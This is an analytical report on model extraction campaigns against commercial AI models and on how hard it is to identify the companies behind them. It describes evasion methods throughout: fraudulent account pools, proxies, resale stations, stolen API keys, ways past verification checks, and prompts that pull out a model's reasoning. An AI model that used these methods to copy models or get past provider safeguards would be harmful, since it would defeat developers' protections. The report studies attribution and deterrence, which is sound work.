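# Who Is Behind a Model Extraction Campaign? The Cost of Identifying Attackers and the Deterrent Value of Penalties

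## What must be known before someone can be punished for copying a model?

Model extraction is the unauthorised copying of an AI model's abilities. The copier sends the model many queries and trains another model on the answers, without needing access to the original model's files. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each reported organised efforts of this kind against their models. That September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies by name in NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026).

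The penalties under discussion in Washington, which include export restrictions, sanctions and criminal cases, all require an identified target. An extraction campaign, meaning a sustained and organised effort at extraction, usually uses many accounts under invented or borrowed names. How hard it is to find out who is behind those accounts depends on how people buy access to a model.

### How a query reaches a model

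The companies behind the strongest commercial models mostly keep them on their own computers or a cloud partner's and sell access through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send queries and receive answers. The provider, the company that serves the model, may be the model's developer or a cloud platform such as Amazon Web Services. When a customer uses Anthropic's Claude through Amazon, the query goes to Amazon, and Anthropic may see little or nothing of it, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

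To use an API, a customer opens an account with an email address, a means of payment and perhaps a phone number. The customer's software attaches the account's secret key to every query, so the provider always knows which account to bill. But the provider knows nothing about the person behind the account beyond what that person chose to enter and what it managed to check.

Each query also carries a return address, the IP address. Clark and Landau (2011), in *Untangling Attribution*, compare it to a street address, which gives a location but not who lives there. The company that supplies the internet connection can often match the address to a paying subscriber. This doesn't identify the sender if the query went through a proxy, a computer that forwards traffic for somebody else, because the model provider sees the proxy's address instead of the customer's. Some proxies run on ordinary home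 connections. In one week of January 2026, Google saw more than 550 hacking groups use addresses from a single network of such proxies, according to Help Net Security's *Google disrupts proxy network used by 550+ threat groups*. A query from one of those addresses could have come from any of these groups or from the household that owns the device.

A broker is any third party that sells or passes on access to a model. An aggregator does this openly, routing its customers' queries to many providers through one interface. A transfer station resells unauthorised access by forwarding queries through accounts it controls. In both cases, the provider deals with the broker's account. Clark and Landau described this pattern long before anyone sold access to chatbots: A asks B for something, B calls on C to help, and C never learns who A is. This normally does no harm, because C can complain to B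 and B can complain to A, but it does harm when B's business depends on hiding who A is.

### When distillation becomes extraction

Distillation means training one model, the "student", on the outputs of another, the "teacher". Developers distill their own models to get smaller versions that cost less to run, and OpenAI offers its business customers tools for this. In the simplest form, the developer writes a large set of prompts, records the teacher's answers and trains the student to answer similarly. The teacher can also write out its reasoning step by step, so that the student learns to imitate the method as well as the result. It can also remove errors from training data, or grade the student's own attempts to provide feedback for training. Researchers have studied distillation as an attack since at least 2016, when, according to *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026), Tramèr and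 colleagues showed that a moderate number of API queries was enough to copy small models such as decision trees.

Distillation becomes extraction when the copier lacks permission, though sources draw that line differently. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, stresses covert access, broken terms of use and the loss of the original's safety measures. CNAS counts only extraction at scale, through unauthorised access, on behalf of a foreign adversary or an entity under its jurisdiction. H.R. 8283, a bill before Congress, defines the attack by the method of access and treats whether an "entity of concern" carried it out as a separate question.

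The CNAS definition depends partly on who is doing the copying. Identity matters under looser definitions as well. Anthropic said in February 2026 that it did not sell Claude in China, so the same request for worked coding solutions could be ordinary business if it came from a firm in Ohio and a breach if it came from a laboratory in Beijing. The Chinese ministry replies that distillation is a neutral and common technique, and the US agencies also call it legitimate in itself. The dispute is over who had access, on what terms, and how the answers were used, and the text of a query is rarely enough to settle any of these questions.

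### Five steps from a query to a defendant

An accuser who wants to punish somebody has to travel the whole of this route:

1. From a query to the account that sent it.
2. From that account to the other accounts under the same control.
3. From the group of accounts to its operator, the person or firm that runs them.
4. From the operator to the beneficiary, the organisation that trains a model on the answers.
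5. From the beneficiary to a legal person within reach, meaning a company or individual that some court or ministry can actually touch.

In an invented case, Kestrel, a developer abroad, pays a contractor to supply two million solved programming tasks. The contractor buys access from a transfer station, which runs 400 accounts with a US provider and also sells to students and translators. The provider's logs tie every query to an account, so the first step takes almost no work. The second step goes fairly well because 380 of the accounts share a handful of payment cards and send variations of one prompt at the same hours. The other twenty paid differently and are missed. The third step succeeds by luck, because whoever opened the accounts used an email address that appears on the station's public shop page.

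The investigation stalls at the fourth step because the station keeps no customer records, or claims to keep none, and the tasks would suit any of three companies that released coding models that season. The provider can identify the station with confidence, but it can only guess that Kestrel was behind the campaign.

If a few dozen queries instead contained a file path with the username of a Kestrel engineer, the provider would no longer need the station's records. Kestrel could still answer that the engineer was working on a private project, or that a contractor supplied the data and never explained where it came from. Even if the provider overcame these defenses, it might find that the company has no office, customer or bank account in any country whose courts would hear the case. Kestrel would then go unpunished even though everyone knew it was responsible. Clark and Landau noticed the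 same problem with spam, where the merchants behind it have to identify themselves to get paid, but distance and unclear law protect the spammers.

Doubts also accumulate with each step. If an investigator is 90 per cent sure of each of the five steps, and the doubts are independent, the probability that the whole chain is right is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. Corroboration reduces doubt. *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, a Hoover Institution essay by Lin, gives the example of several radars that each detect a faint target in the same place. Any one of them could easily be wrong, but it is unlikely that all of them are, provided they work independently. Two independent clues that would each turn up by coincidence one time in ten would turn up together one time in a hundred. A clue like the engineer's username is especially useful because it bears directly on the beneficiary and does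 not depend on the steps in between.

### Detection, linkage and attribution

People often use "attribution" for everything an investigator does, which hides how much can go right before anybody has a name.

Detection means noticing that extraction is under way. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) treats this as a problem of monitoring traffic, because each query is plausible by itself and the suspicious signal emerges only over many requests. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a prompt that asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and show its complete reasoning. Any business might send that prompt, but when variations arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, an innocent explanation becomes hard to believe.

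Linkage, which covers the second step of the chain, means showing that several accounts are under common control without yet knowing who controls them. Lin compares it to fingerprints, which can show that the same person was present at two break-ins but can't identify that person unless a database already matches the prints to a name.

Attribution is naming the person or organisation responsible. Lin divides it into finding the machine, the human at the keyboard and the party ultimately to blame, and he argues that the last of these is partly a legal and political judgment that technical evidence alone cannot settle. In an extraction case, the beneficiary may have ordered the campaign, bought the answers knowing where they came from, or bought them without asking. Lawfare quotes Anthropic's accusation that operators "affiliated with" Alibaba and its AI lab ran a campaign. "Affiliated" could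 describe an employee following instructions or a contractor at some remove, and a penalty might be fair in only one of those cases. The Chinese ministry has rejected the US agencies' allegations, including those against Alibaba.

An investigator does not have to find these things in order. Lin describes how, in 2013, the security firm Mandiant attributed a long espionage campaign to a particular unit of the Chinese army with high confidence but remained unsure of the real names of the people at the keyboards.

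### What the identification is for

Lin's rule is that an accuser needs more confidence to justify a more severe response.

A provider that wants to ban accounts needs the first step of the chain, and preferably the second. Clark and Landau point out that blocking an innocent machine for a few minutes does it little harm. A mistaken account ban does somewhat more harm, because it lasts longer and can cut off a real business, but the provider can restore the account the same day.

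Publicly naming an attacker requires the fourth step. The accuser chooses its own standard of proof and has to convince readers rather than a judge. Anthropic, for example, wrote that it had attributed three campaigns to specific laboratories "with high confidence".

To impose sanctions, officials must identify the exact legal entity, but they don't have to persuade a jury, and the entity may be well outside the reach of US courts. One such sanction is placement on the US Commerce Department's Entity List, which names foreign parties to which exports need a licence. The agencies' September advisory already gave registered names such as Beijing Moonshot Technology Co., Ltd. But by mid-October 2026, the US government had not added any Chinese model company to the list over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (CTB with Zhou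 Zhou, 2026).

To win a lawsuit, a plaintiff needs a defendant whom the court can reach and evidence that outweighs the other side's. Prosecutors must prove their case beyond reasonable doubt, usually against particular people.

The easiest party to punish may be the wrong one. Lin argues that deterrence has to work on the party ultimately responsible, because that party can always hire someone else. In the invented case, a ban would close some of the transfer station's accounts and a prosecution might put its owner in prison, but Kestrel could buy from a competitor the next week.

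### What "cheap" means

An identification is cheap if the cost to the investigator of making one more, *m*, is less than the cost to the attacker of one more disguise, *d* (*m* < *d*). The fixed cost of having an investigation team, *F*, is counted separately because the provider pays it regardless of how many campaigns the team catches. Lin draws a similar distinction, describing the capacity for attribution as partly a matter of investment, both in infrastructure and in the effort each case demands.

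Invented figures show why the columns should stay separate. Suppose a provider spends $3 million a year on staff and detection software, each additional ban costs it $2, and each replacement account costs the attacker $40. Identification for a ban is cheap by the definition, but the provider would still have to force about 79,000 replacements in a year before the attackers spent as much as it did.

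Part of *d* is the expense of getting past account checks. Risky Business lists the hurdles to opening an Anthropic account from China, including phone verification, a credit card and a live biometric check, and describes middlemen who supply a way past each one. Some recruit people in poor countries to complete the verification in person. A transfer station spreads this expense over all its customers, so a single campaign bears only part of it. CNAS found that one such station, CloseAI, listed a "ban cost" among its ordinary operating expenses.

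Both *m* and *d* change along the chain. Suppose that proving in court who runs a transfer station costs $500,000, and that the owner can reopen under a new company name for $5,000. Identification at that level is a hundred times too expensive. Kestrel, the beneficiary, has staff, investors and a product with its name on it, and cannot discard them as a station discards a shell company. Once exposed, it needs a new contractor and a new route to the model, and it has to find and correct whatever habit gave it away. An expensive identification could therefore still cost little relative to the attacker's loss, if it reaches Kestrel and has consequences.

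Identifying the same campaign can cost a provider little for a ban but be ruinously expensive for a court case, mostly because of where the evidence is. The provider can decide on a ban alone, using only its own logs. For a court, it may need the broker's customer list, a payment company's records and internal evidence from the beneficiary showing what the new model learned from, all of which other people hold, often abroad. CNAS notes that even a lawful aggregator, which could identify the customer behind each query, has no obligation to tell the provider.

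A defendant can also contest the evidence. The provider may then have to reveal how it detected the campaign, which helps later attackers avoid the same mistake. Lin reports that Google warns users about state-backed hackers but, for this reason, declines to explain how it knows.

Logs are also less persuasive to a jury than a technician might expect. An FBI official told Landau that in attribution "you're not looking for a computer; you're looking for a person", and she and Clark expect the convincing proof to come from search warrants and following the money. An American investigator cannot serve a search warrant on a laboratory in Beijing, and is unlikely to get help from a government that regards the conduct as normal commercial practice.

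## How do accounts, proxies and brokers hide the customer?

A provider can search its own logs without a warrant, but what it can learn from them depends on the route a query took. CNAS sorts the evidence into four kinds of signal. Prompt signals are what the customer asks and what the model answers. Identity signals include the account's age, key, email address and payment method. Network signals come from the IP address, which may belong to an office, a home or a rented server. Behavioural signals are patterns over time, such as the number of queries, a template that recurs across many accounts, or a sudden move to a new model when it comes out.

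CNAS follows these signals through six actors: US developers, cloud platforms, aggregators, routers that customers run themselves, transfer stations, and the Chinese developers it accuses of collecting the answers. On every route, the full prompt reaches whoever runs the model, because the model couldn't answer without it. The other signals may be lost on the way, or may describe someone other than the customer when they arrive.

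### Buying directly or through a cloud platform

A direct account is the easiest to investigate because the developer sees the prompts and answers, the account details, the IP address behind each query and the account's full history. But the name, card and phone number may belong to somebody else, and the IP address may be a proxy's, so the prompts and the account's behaviour are the most reliable evidence.

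An account registered under a real name may still be used by several people. According to the NSA, CISA and the FBI, Chinese AI companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them across teams of developers. The agencies advise providers to look for accounts whose usage is out of proportion to their plan. High usage is weak evidence of sharing by itself, since some individual subscribers leave a coding assistant running all day.

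Developers also see only their own part of a campaign. CNAS gives the example of a customer who queries GPT-5.5 through OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon. If the customer sends 300,000 queries by each route, each company sees a fairly large customer, but none knows that the total is 900,000. The agencies believe the accused companies spread their queries deliberately and use software that switches to another route when a provider blocks one.

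A cloud platform that serves another company's model has all four signals, but it has less reason to study them. A developer loses its lead if a competitor copies its model. Amazon and Microsoft earn money by offering many models, and CNAS points out that the big cloud platforms also serve open models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, three of the companies accused of extraction. (Google is a partial exception because it sells access to its own Gemini models.)

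Privacy terms also limit what a model's developer can see. Amazon promises that "users' inputs and model outputs are not shared with any model providers". Business customers have good reason to want this promise, since they may be sending source code or their clients' files. But Anthropic may therefore be unable to search Claude queries sent through Amazon for extraction patterns, and may have to rely on Amazon to do it. CNAS adds that privacy commitments may also limit what Amazon's own staff can do with the data, and that a cloud company's security and commercial teams may each hold only part of the picture. Amazon still has the account, the payment record and the prompts.

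### Aggregators and self-hosted routers

When a customer asks for Claude through an aggregator such as OpenRouter, which CNAS calls a commercial token mixer, the aggregator can send the query from its own servers with its own key. The provider still receives the prompt, but the identity and network signals describe the aggregator, and the behavioural signals combine the activity of all its customers. This makes it hard for the provider to tell whether a query came from Shanghai or Chicago.

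The aggregator may also divide one customer's queries among several providers, so that no provider sees the full volume. The aggregator does see it, and it holds what CNAS calls "bridging data", the record that connects a customer to the queries sent on their behalf. An aggregator is the most promising broker for an investigator to approach because it has this record, operates openly, and would lose its business if the providers cut it off. Its safeguards currently depend on the customer's honesty. OpenRouter, for example, can limit queries to models whose developers permit distillation, but only if the customer turns that setting on.

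A customer can also run routing software on its own machines. No third party then holds any bridging data, so an investigator has no company to subpoena for it. CNAS calls the attribution problem here "absolute" for this reason and because the customer controls the router, but that overstates what the router hides. The router sends queries through accounts, and if Kestrel, the invented developer from the earlier example, had opened those accounts in its own name, the provider would see that name. CNAS itself notes that the software doesn't automatically obscure identity or network signals. To hide, the customer has to add something else, such as bought accounts and proxies.

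### One query through a transfer station

Suppose Kestrel's contractor wants the solution to one programming task. The contractor has bought a key from a transfer station, and its software sends the prompt to the station's server instead of to Anthropic.

The prompt first crosses a Chinese telephone company's network. The carrier can see which subscriber contacted which server, when, and how much data passed between them, but it normally can't read the text because connections of this kind are encrypted. In an April 2026 report, the House Select Committee on the CCP, a US congressional committee, found that the stations it examined used networks run by China Telecom and China Unicom. It concluded that every prompt and answer was accessible to entities answerable to the Chinese state, which goes further than the evidence supports. If the authorities wanted to read the prompts, they could more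 easily ask the station, which, like the carrier, must cooperate with the security services if it operates in China.

At the station, software checks the contractor's key, deducts the price from the contractor's balance, picks one of the station's own accounts and forwards the prompt with that account's key. The operator can keep a copy of everything. *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Lenhard, 2026) found that almost every station it examined ran one of two free programs, which manage users, logs and billing. Many companies use these programs lawfully to share their own accounts among their staff. In a transfer station, the programs' records can show which customer sent which query.

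The station may itself buy access from a wholesaler. Lenhard describes wholesalers that pool dozens or hundreds of accounts and sell access to many stations. The House committee, citing Chatfire's own website, identifies the firm as a wholesaler that supplies more than 70 smaller operators and handles over $1 million of API usage a day. A wholesaler receives the prompt but knows only which station sent it.

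The prompt then leaves through a server or proxy outside China and reaches Anthropic through an account with no connection to Kestrel. The network address can also mislead investigators. On a blog affiliated with another reseller, BianXie AI, the committee found records of OpenAI accounts registered through the networks of Yale and Columbia. An investigator who relied on the network address would have started with those universities.

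| Who handles the query | Prompt | Identity | Network origin | Behaviour over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese carrier | Normally encrypted | Its own subscriber | The subscriber's real address | Times and volumes of traffic to the station |
| Transfer station | Full text | Whatever the customer entered, plus the payment | The customer's address, or a proxy's | The customer's history with the station |
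| Wholesaler, if there is one | Full text | The station | The station's server | All the station's customers together |
| Company hosting the last server | Normally encrypted | Whoever rents the server | The machines at both ends | Times and volumes |
| Provider | Full text | The borrowed or invented account | The last server or proxy | Several customers mixed in each account |

Some brokers see less than the station in this example. CNAS notes that a broker that only resells account credentials, or only provides network routing, may see little of what its customers do.

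Anthropic calls a network of replaceable accounts of this kind a "hydra cluster", and found one that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When the provider bans an account, the station sends the next query through another, and the customer may not notice. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) reports that suppliers can have a new proxy working within hours of a ban.

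Account rotation also leaves the provider with less evidence about each account. A new account has no past behaviour to examine, and spreading requests across many accounts keeps each one's history short. The three campaigns that Anthropic reported in February involved over 16 million exchanges across about 24,000 accounts, an average of roughly 670 per account. A busy programmer using a coding assistant could easily produce that many.

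### The ordinary customers

Most of the demand for transfer stations seems to come from people who just want to use the model. In WIRED's *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic's Geolocation Restrictions*, academics and engineers in China said they preferred Claude to Chinese models for writing code. Qian's list of customers includes professors, students, hobbyists, companies that use the access internally, application developers who build it into their products, and small resellers who buy wholesale.

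The sellers make little effort to hide. In one office building in Beijing's Haidian district, six of the roughly 30 tenants sell access to American models, according to an occupant quoted in The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman et al., 2026) describes how these resellers advertise on GitHub, Taobao and Telegram, take payment in yuan, and forward customers' requests through accounts registered abroad.

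Nobody has a reliable measure of the whole market. The House committee reports that top listings for Claude on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, showed 50,000 transactions and 7,000 repeat purchases. It took those figures from Qian's earlier *How to Use Banned US Models in China*, published in June 2025, so they are weak evidence about the market in 2026. A purchase could also be anything from a trial to a year's supply.

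The security firm Team Cymru counted servers instead. It confirmed 10,867 transfer-station servers in eight days of scanning and later found more than 80,000 (Markovic, 2026, *80,000 relay servers help users in China*). There are probably far fewer businesses than servers, because one business can run many. The count might also include some private proxies, which Qian says some developers set up to avoid trusting a stranger with their data.

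### How the discounts are possible

Providers charge by the token, a unit of text that is often shorter than a word. Qian found that transfer stations usually charge 1 yuan for tokens that cost $1 from the provider, a discount of about 86 per cent at seven yuan to the dollar. Of the 49 stations Lenhard tracked, the ten cheapest all had median discounts above 94 per cent. One package offered $3,333 of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan, or about $60.

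Chinese developers explain these prices with the phrase "one fish, three meals". The first meal is the profit from reselling cheap access, which may come from free trial credits, other people's unused quotas, or discounts meant for universities and companies. A station can also divide a $200 monthly subscription among several users, because it allows far more use than $200 would buy at the ordinary API price.

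Some stations probably pay nothing for their access. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) reports underground markets for stolen model credentials. *LLMjacking* (David, 2026) gives figures from the same investigation. Some victims received more than $100,000 of fraudulent charges in a day, and a service named Jet Night sold an unlimited plan for about $60 a month, which Google believes ran on stolen keys. Stolen keys complicate attribution because every identity signal on the account is genuine but belongs to the victim. Lenhard also found pools stocked with access taken from consumer products built on the models, in which case the provider may see the account of an innocent software company.

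A station can also profit by charging the customer for an expensive model and sending the query to a cheaper one. Qian cites an audit of 17 such services by researchers at the CISPA Helmholtz Center in Germany, in which access sold as "Gemini-2.5" scored 37 per cent on a medical test, against 84 per cent for the official API. The advertised discounts therefore overstate what some customers save. A query in the station's records may also never have reached the provider listed beside it, so an investigator might find that the two companies' logs don't match even if both were kept honestly.

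Stations treat bans as a business expense. The House committee found that CloseAI's pricing page lists "ban cost" alongside card-processing fees, currency exchange and bandwidth. Suppose a replacement account costs $40, as in the earlier example, and carries $800 of sales before the provider closes it. The ban then costs the station 5 per cent of those sales, which it can recover by charging slightly more, while the customer keeps working.

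CloseAI also advertises "model distillation training" as a use for its service, according to the committee, and claims Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent as clients. The client list comes from CloseAI's own advertising. If it is accurate, it shows only that someone at those companies bought access, possibly for programming or translation rather than distillation.

### When the logs are the product

The third source of profit is the customers' data. Okta's *free tokens for sale* warns that a reseller operating this kind of gateway sees every prompt and could leak or sell it. Coding assistant logs are especially valuable because they contain real engineering problems, the model's attempts at them, and often the version that finally worked. A developer could train a model on these logs without sending any queries of its own.

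Several Chinese developers say that stations use cheap access to attract customers and make their real profit from the logs. Qian found datasets of Claude's reasoning on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, with no clear account of where they came from, but she could not verify that stations systematically collect and sell logs. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, noted that her report relied largely on interviews and circumstantial evidence. The low prices don't prove that stations sell logs, since stolen keys and swapped models could also explain them.

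If the trade does exist, it completely separates the beneficiary from the queries. Suppose Kestrel buys a year of logs from the station. The prompts came from students and programmers working on their own problems, with no repeated template or common purpose. A provider looking for an extraction campaign would find nothing unusual, because there was no campaign when the queries were sent. It could trace every query to the person who typed it and still not find Kestrel.

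Middlemen may also collect answers at a client's request. Lenhard quotes an anonymous forum user who says that specialist firms distil American models for Chinese developers, and that the industry is worth billions of yuan. The user declined to name the developers. An anonymous claim is poor evidence of the industry's size, but such an arrangement would be easy to set up and would put another company between the station and the developer.

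### What mixed traffic does to the evidence

Suppose the station in the Kestrel example forwards 20 million queries in six months, two million of which are Kestrel's programming tasks, and spreads all of them evenly over its 400 accounts. Each account then sends 50,000 queries, and nine in ten are other customers' homework, translation or ordinary code. An analyst who looks at only one account sees what appears to be a single heavy user with varied interests.

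If the provider links the 400 accounts and examines their queries together, it will easily notice two million variations on one prompt. It will then know that extraction took place and which accounts carried it, but almost nothing about who ordered it. Kestrel's prompts carry the same identity and network signals as a student's homework, because those signals all belong to the station. If a second laboratory bought similar tasks from the station in the same months, the provider might count the two campaigns as one.

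Ordinary customers can also behave in ways that investigators associate with copying. CNAS lists moving quickly to newly released models as one behavioural signal. Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) found that payments from wallets with suspected links to China rose above normal in the days after American model launches. A laboratory collecting training data would want the newest model immediately, but engineers also told WIRED that they were eager to try each release. Chainalysis acknowledges that its data cannot confirm the cause of the rise.

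Team Cymru had the same difficulty with network traffic. Seventeen of the servers it studied sent data straight to Anthropic's API, uploading about 81 gigabytes and downloading about 1.4, a ratio of 58 to 1. The researchers thought this could be consistent with large-scale automated querying, but they couldn't tell whether it was distillation because they couldn't read the prompts. The ratio is only weak evidence of distillation, since a coding assistant typically sends the relevant files and the conversation so far with each request and may get back only a few changed lines.

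Identifying the customer would not always show whether they were distilling a model. The US agencies allege that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, for internal software work as well as for distillation. A receipt showing that a MiniMax engineer bought access would be consistent with either use, so an investigator would still need the prompts sent with that access.

### Which records would identify the customer?

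The station's database is the most direct source, because it can connect a customer's key to a balance, a payment and a list of queries. The latest version of one popular program for running such stations also includes a feature for auditing prompts. But the operator has good reason to withhold or delete the database, and its entries may not identify the customer. Okta found that many sellers ask for no personal information when a customer opens an account, so a contractor who registered with a throwaway email address would be listed only under that address.

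Payment companies may have better names. WeChat and Alipay can see whose account paid the station, but their records are in China, where the government rejects the accusations. Chainalysis surveyed 100 of these services and found that 40 accepted cryptocurrency, mostly stablecoins, whose value follows that of an ordinary currency. Anyone can see transfers between wallets on a public blockchain, so an investigator can follow this money without the station's help. Identifying a wallet's owner usually requires records from an exchange where the owner bought or sold coins. A payment record shows only that someone bought access, so the investigator still has to match it to the queries.

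American investigators could obtain some of the evidence. Team Cymru found a cluster of 304 transfer-station servers hosted with a few companies in the United States. More than 4,000 addresses in China and Hong Kong connected to them, uploading about 14 terabytes in eight days. The hosting companies know who rents the servers, and the disks may hold the station's database. Connection records could also show which Chinese address sent data to a station shortly before the station sent a similar amount to a provider. Such matches would often be ambiguous because thousands of customers are active at once. Even a good match would produce only an address, which a Chinese carrier would have to connect to a subscriber. The first 10,867 servers were also spread over 457 networks, with no hosting company holding more than about 11 per cent of them, so investigators could not rely on finding everything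 in a few places.

For the other routes, companies that have no part in the deception hold most of the useful records. An aggregator can connect its customers to their queries, and a cloud platform can do the same for the models it serves. CNAS and the US agencies both want these companies to compare their records with the developers'. CNAS suggests exchanging hashes, short codes computed from prompts, so that two companies can tell when they have received the same prompt without revealing its text. This would help link the parts of a campaign that a customer had split among several providers. It would work less well on reworded prompts, since even a small change normally produces a different hash. Companies also hesitate to share because the law is unclear. The Stored Communications Act restricts what they can disclose about their customers, and cooperation among competitors can raise antitrust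 questions.

Only the beneficiary's files can show directly that the answers went into a model. If Kestrel bought its tasks from a contractor, those files might include an invoice, two million solved problems and a record of the training run that used them. These records would be on Kestrel's computers, or perhaps the contractor's, and neither company has ever had an account with the provider.

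## How were the known campaigns traced to named companies?

A provider does occasionally see such records, because engineers at some of the accused companies used American models for their ordinary work. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, a threat report published on 10 September 2026, Anthropic found that SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude and used them for distillation. Tracing those conversations would not have led to SenseTime, but Anthropic reports that the company also used Claude to write the software that processed the transcripts, and to launch and monitor its training runs.

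When accusers have explained how they identified a company, they have often pointed to a slip of this kind. In several of the largest cases, they have explained very little.

### The accusations of February 2026

In February, Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. It didn't say how many of the roughly 24,000 accounts each company used, except that Moonshot used hundreds. For all three, it cited matching IP addresses, signs of shared infrastructure, and request metadata, which is the information sent with a query besides the prompt. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

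The DeepSeek accounts shared payment methods, followed identical patterns and sent synchronised traffic. This is good evidence that the accounts were linked, but it doesn't show who controlled them. Anthropic then used request metadata to trace the accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek. If that is right, the metadata directly identifies the beneficiary, as the engineer's username does in the Kestrel example.

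Moonshot's accounts were harder to recognise as a group because they were of several types and accessed Claude by several routes. Their metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff, which matters because a company can more easily disown a junior engineer's private project than the work of the people who run its research.

Anthropic says it detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax launched its own model. When a new Claude model came out, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Anthropic identified the company from metadata and infrastructure, then checked the campaign's timing against MiniMax's public product plans. Timing alone is weak evidence, since several laboratories may have a coding model due in the same season. It is more persuasive if Anthropic had settled on MiniMax before MiniMax's launch, because the launch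 could then have proved it wrong. But Anthropic published the name only after the launch, so outsiders can't tell when it identified the company.

Anthropic also hasn't said which metadata it used. The customer's software fills in some of the metadata, so a rival could in principle insert a Moonshot engineer's name. This seems unlikely, since the rival would have to fake the metadata across millions of queries and pay for them, but readers can't rule it out without seeing the metadata.

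"What we can say with confidence is they distilled us at scale," Anthropic's Klein says in Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*. Klein called the resulting improvement in the Chinese models "substantial" but could not quantify it precisely.

Google disclosed a much smaller attack that month, of 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare. A query count can show the size of an attempt to copy a model, but it doesn't help with the later steps of the chain.

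OpenAI named DeepSeek in a memo to the House Select Committee on the CCP, alleging that the company had reached OpenAI's models through third-party routers that disguised the source of the queries, and had collected the answers automatically for distillation. OpenAI and Microsoft had been investigating DeepSeek since January 2025, when users noticed that its new R1 model behaved suspiciously like ChatGPT. The investigators therefore had a suspect before they had identified the accounts. Starting with a suspect makes the search much easier, but it also makes it easier to mistake ambiguous traffic for confirmation.

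### Alibaba

Anthropic's next accusation was larger and came with less explanation. In a letter dated 10 June to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, it attributed more than 28.8 million exchanges to operators affiliated with Alibaba and its AI lab, Qwen. Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* reported that the operators used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. An Anthropic spokesperson declined to discuss the specifics of the letter, according to The Edge Singapore.

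The letter did address the last step of the chain, whether anyone can reach the company. According to *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026), Anthropic pointed out that Alibaba is listed on the New York Stock Exchange, has operations in the United States and answers to American investors and regulators. This makes Alibaba a much easier target than Kestrel, the invented developer with no office or bank account within reach, but it doesn't help establish whether Alibaba ran the accounts.

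By September, Anthropic was attributing over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. Alibaba's software added a fixed prompt to each request, which made Claude write out its reasoning before answering. According to Anthropic, Alibaba then converted the transcripts into training data for its Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 models. On the busiest day, more than 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million exchanges.

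Anthropic doesn't say how it linked the accounts or connected them to Alibaba. A prompt repeated in every request would be a convenient way to link accounts, but Anthropic describes it only as the method of extracting the reasoning.

Most of the traffic came through two pools of accounts. The first had nearly 5,000 accounts, which used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and home internet connections as proxies. When Anthropic banned this pool, Alibaba quickly moved to the second. Anthropic found that some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Its total for Alibaba therefore depends on how well it separated the three companies' requests.

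The June and September figures can't be added together, since both cover 1 May to 5 June. They are also hard to reconcile, because Anthropic counted almost 25,000 accounts in about six weeks of spring, but one of the two main pools it described in September had fewer than 5,000. The other pool may have been much larger, or Alibaba may have switched to using fewer accounts more heavily.

A provider's logs don't normally show which model a customer later trains, so it isn't clear how Anthropic learned what it says happened inside Alibaba. One possible source is the work of Alibaba's engineers, who also used Claude to build internal systems for developing models. The files they gave Claude could have included training code and the names of unreleased models. Anthropic doesn't confirm that it learned about Qwen this way.

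### Relays and a shell company

In a relay, a company forwards its own users' requests to another company's model. Anthropic found that Moonshot silently forwarded customers' Kimi requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. In one ten-day period, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Anthropic attributed over 23 million exchanges between May and July to Moonshot, including those Moonshot collected by other means.

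DeepSeek relayed requests more selectively, according to the same report. It checked incoming requests for signs that the user was working with an outside coding tool, such as Claude Code, and forwarded some of the matching requests to Claude. Anthropic counted more than 12.1 million exchanges over 14 days in July. Xiaomi answered users with its own model, but saved the conversations and later replayed them to Claude to produce training data. Anthropic counted more than 400,000 of these exchanges over 20 days in March and April.

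Names in relayed prompts can mislead an investigator. One Kimi user, who Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance data about a person in Chengdu. DeepSeek relayed requests from an IT operator handling data from a Russian defence agency. An analyst who assumed that the people writing the prompts were the customers would have accused users who thought they were using a Chinese model.

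On the other hand, a relay is unusually easy to test. Someone could send Kimi a request containing a random phrase, and Anthropic could search its logs for the phrase a few seconds later. The tester would have to use Moonshot's own service, because many of the relayed requests came through third-party routing services, which could themselves swap one model for another. A match would show that Moonshot, or a contractor working for it, had forwarded the request, no matter which broker's accounts were used. Anthropic doesn't report having run such a test.

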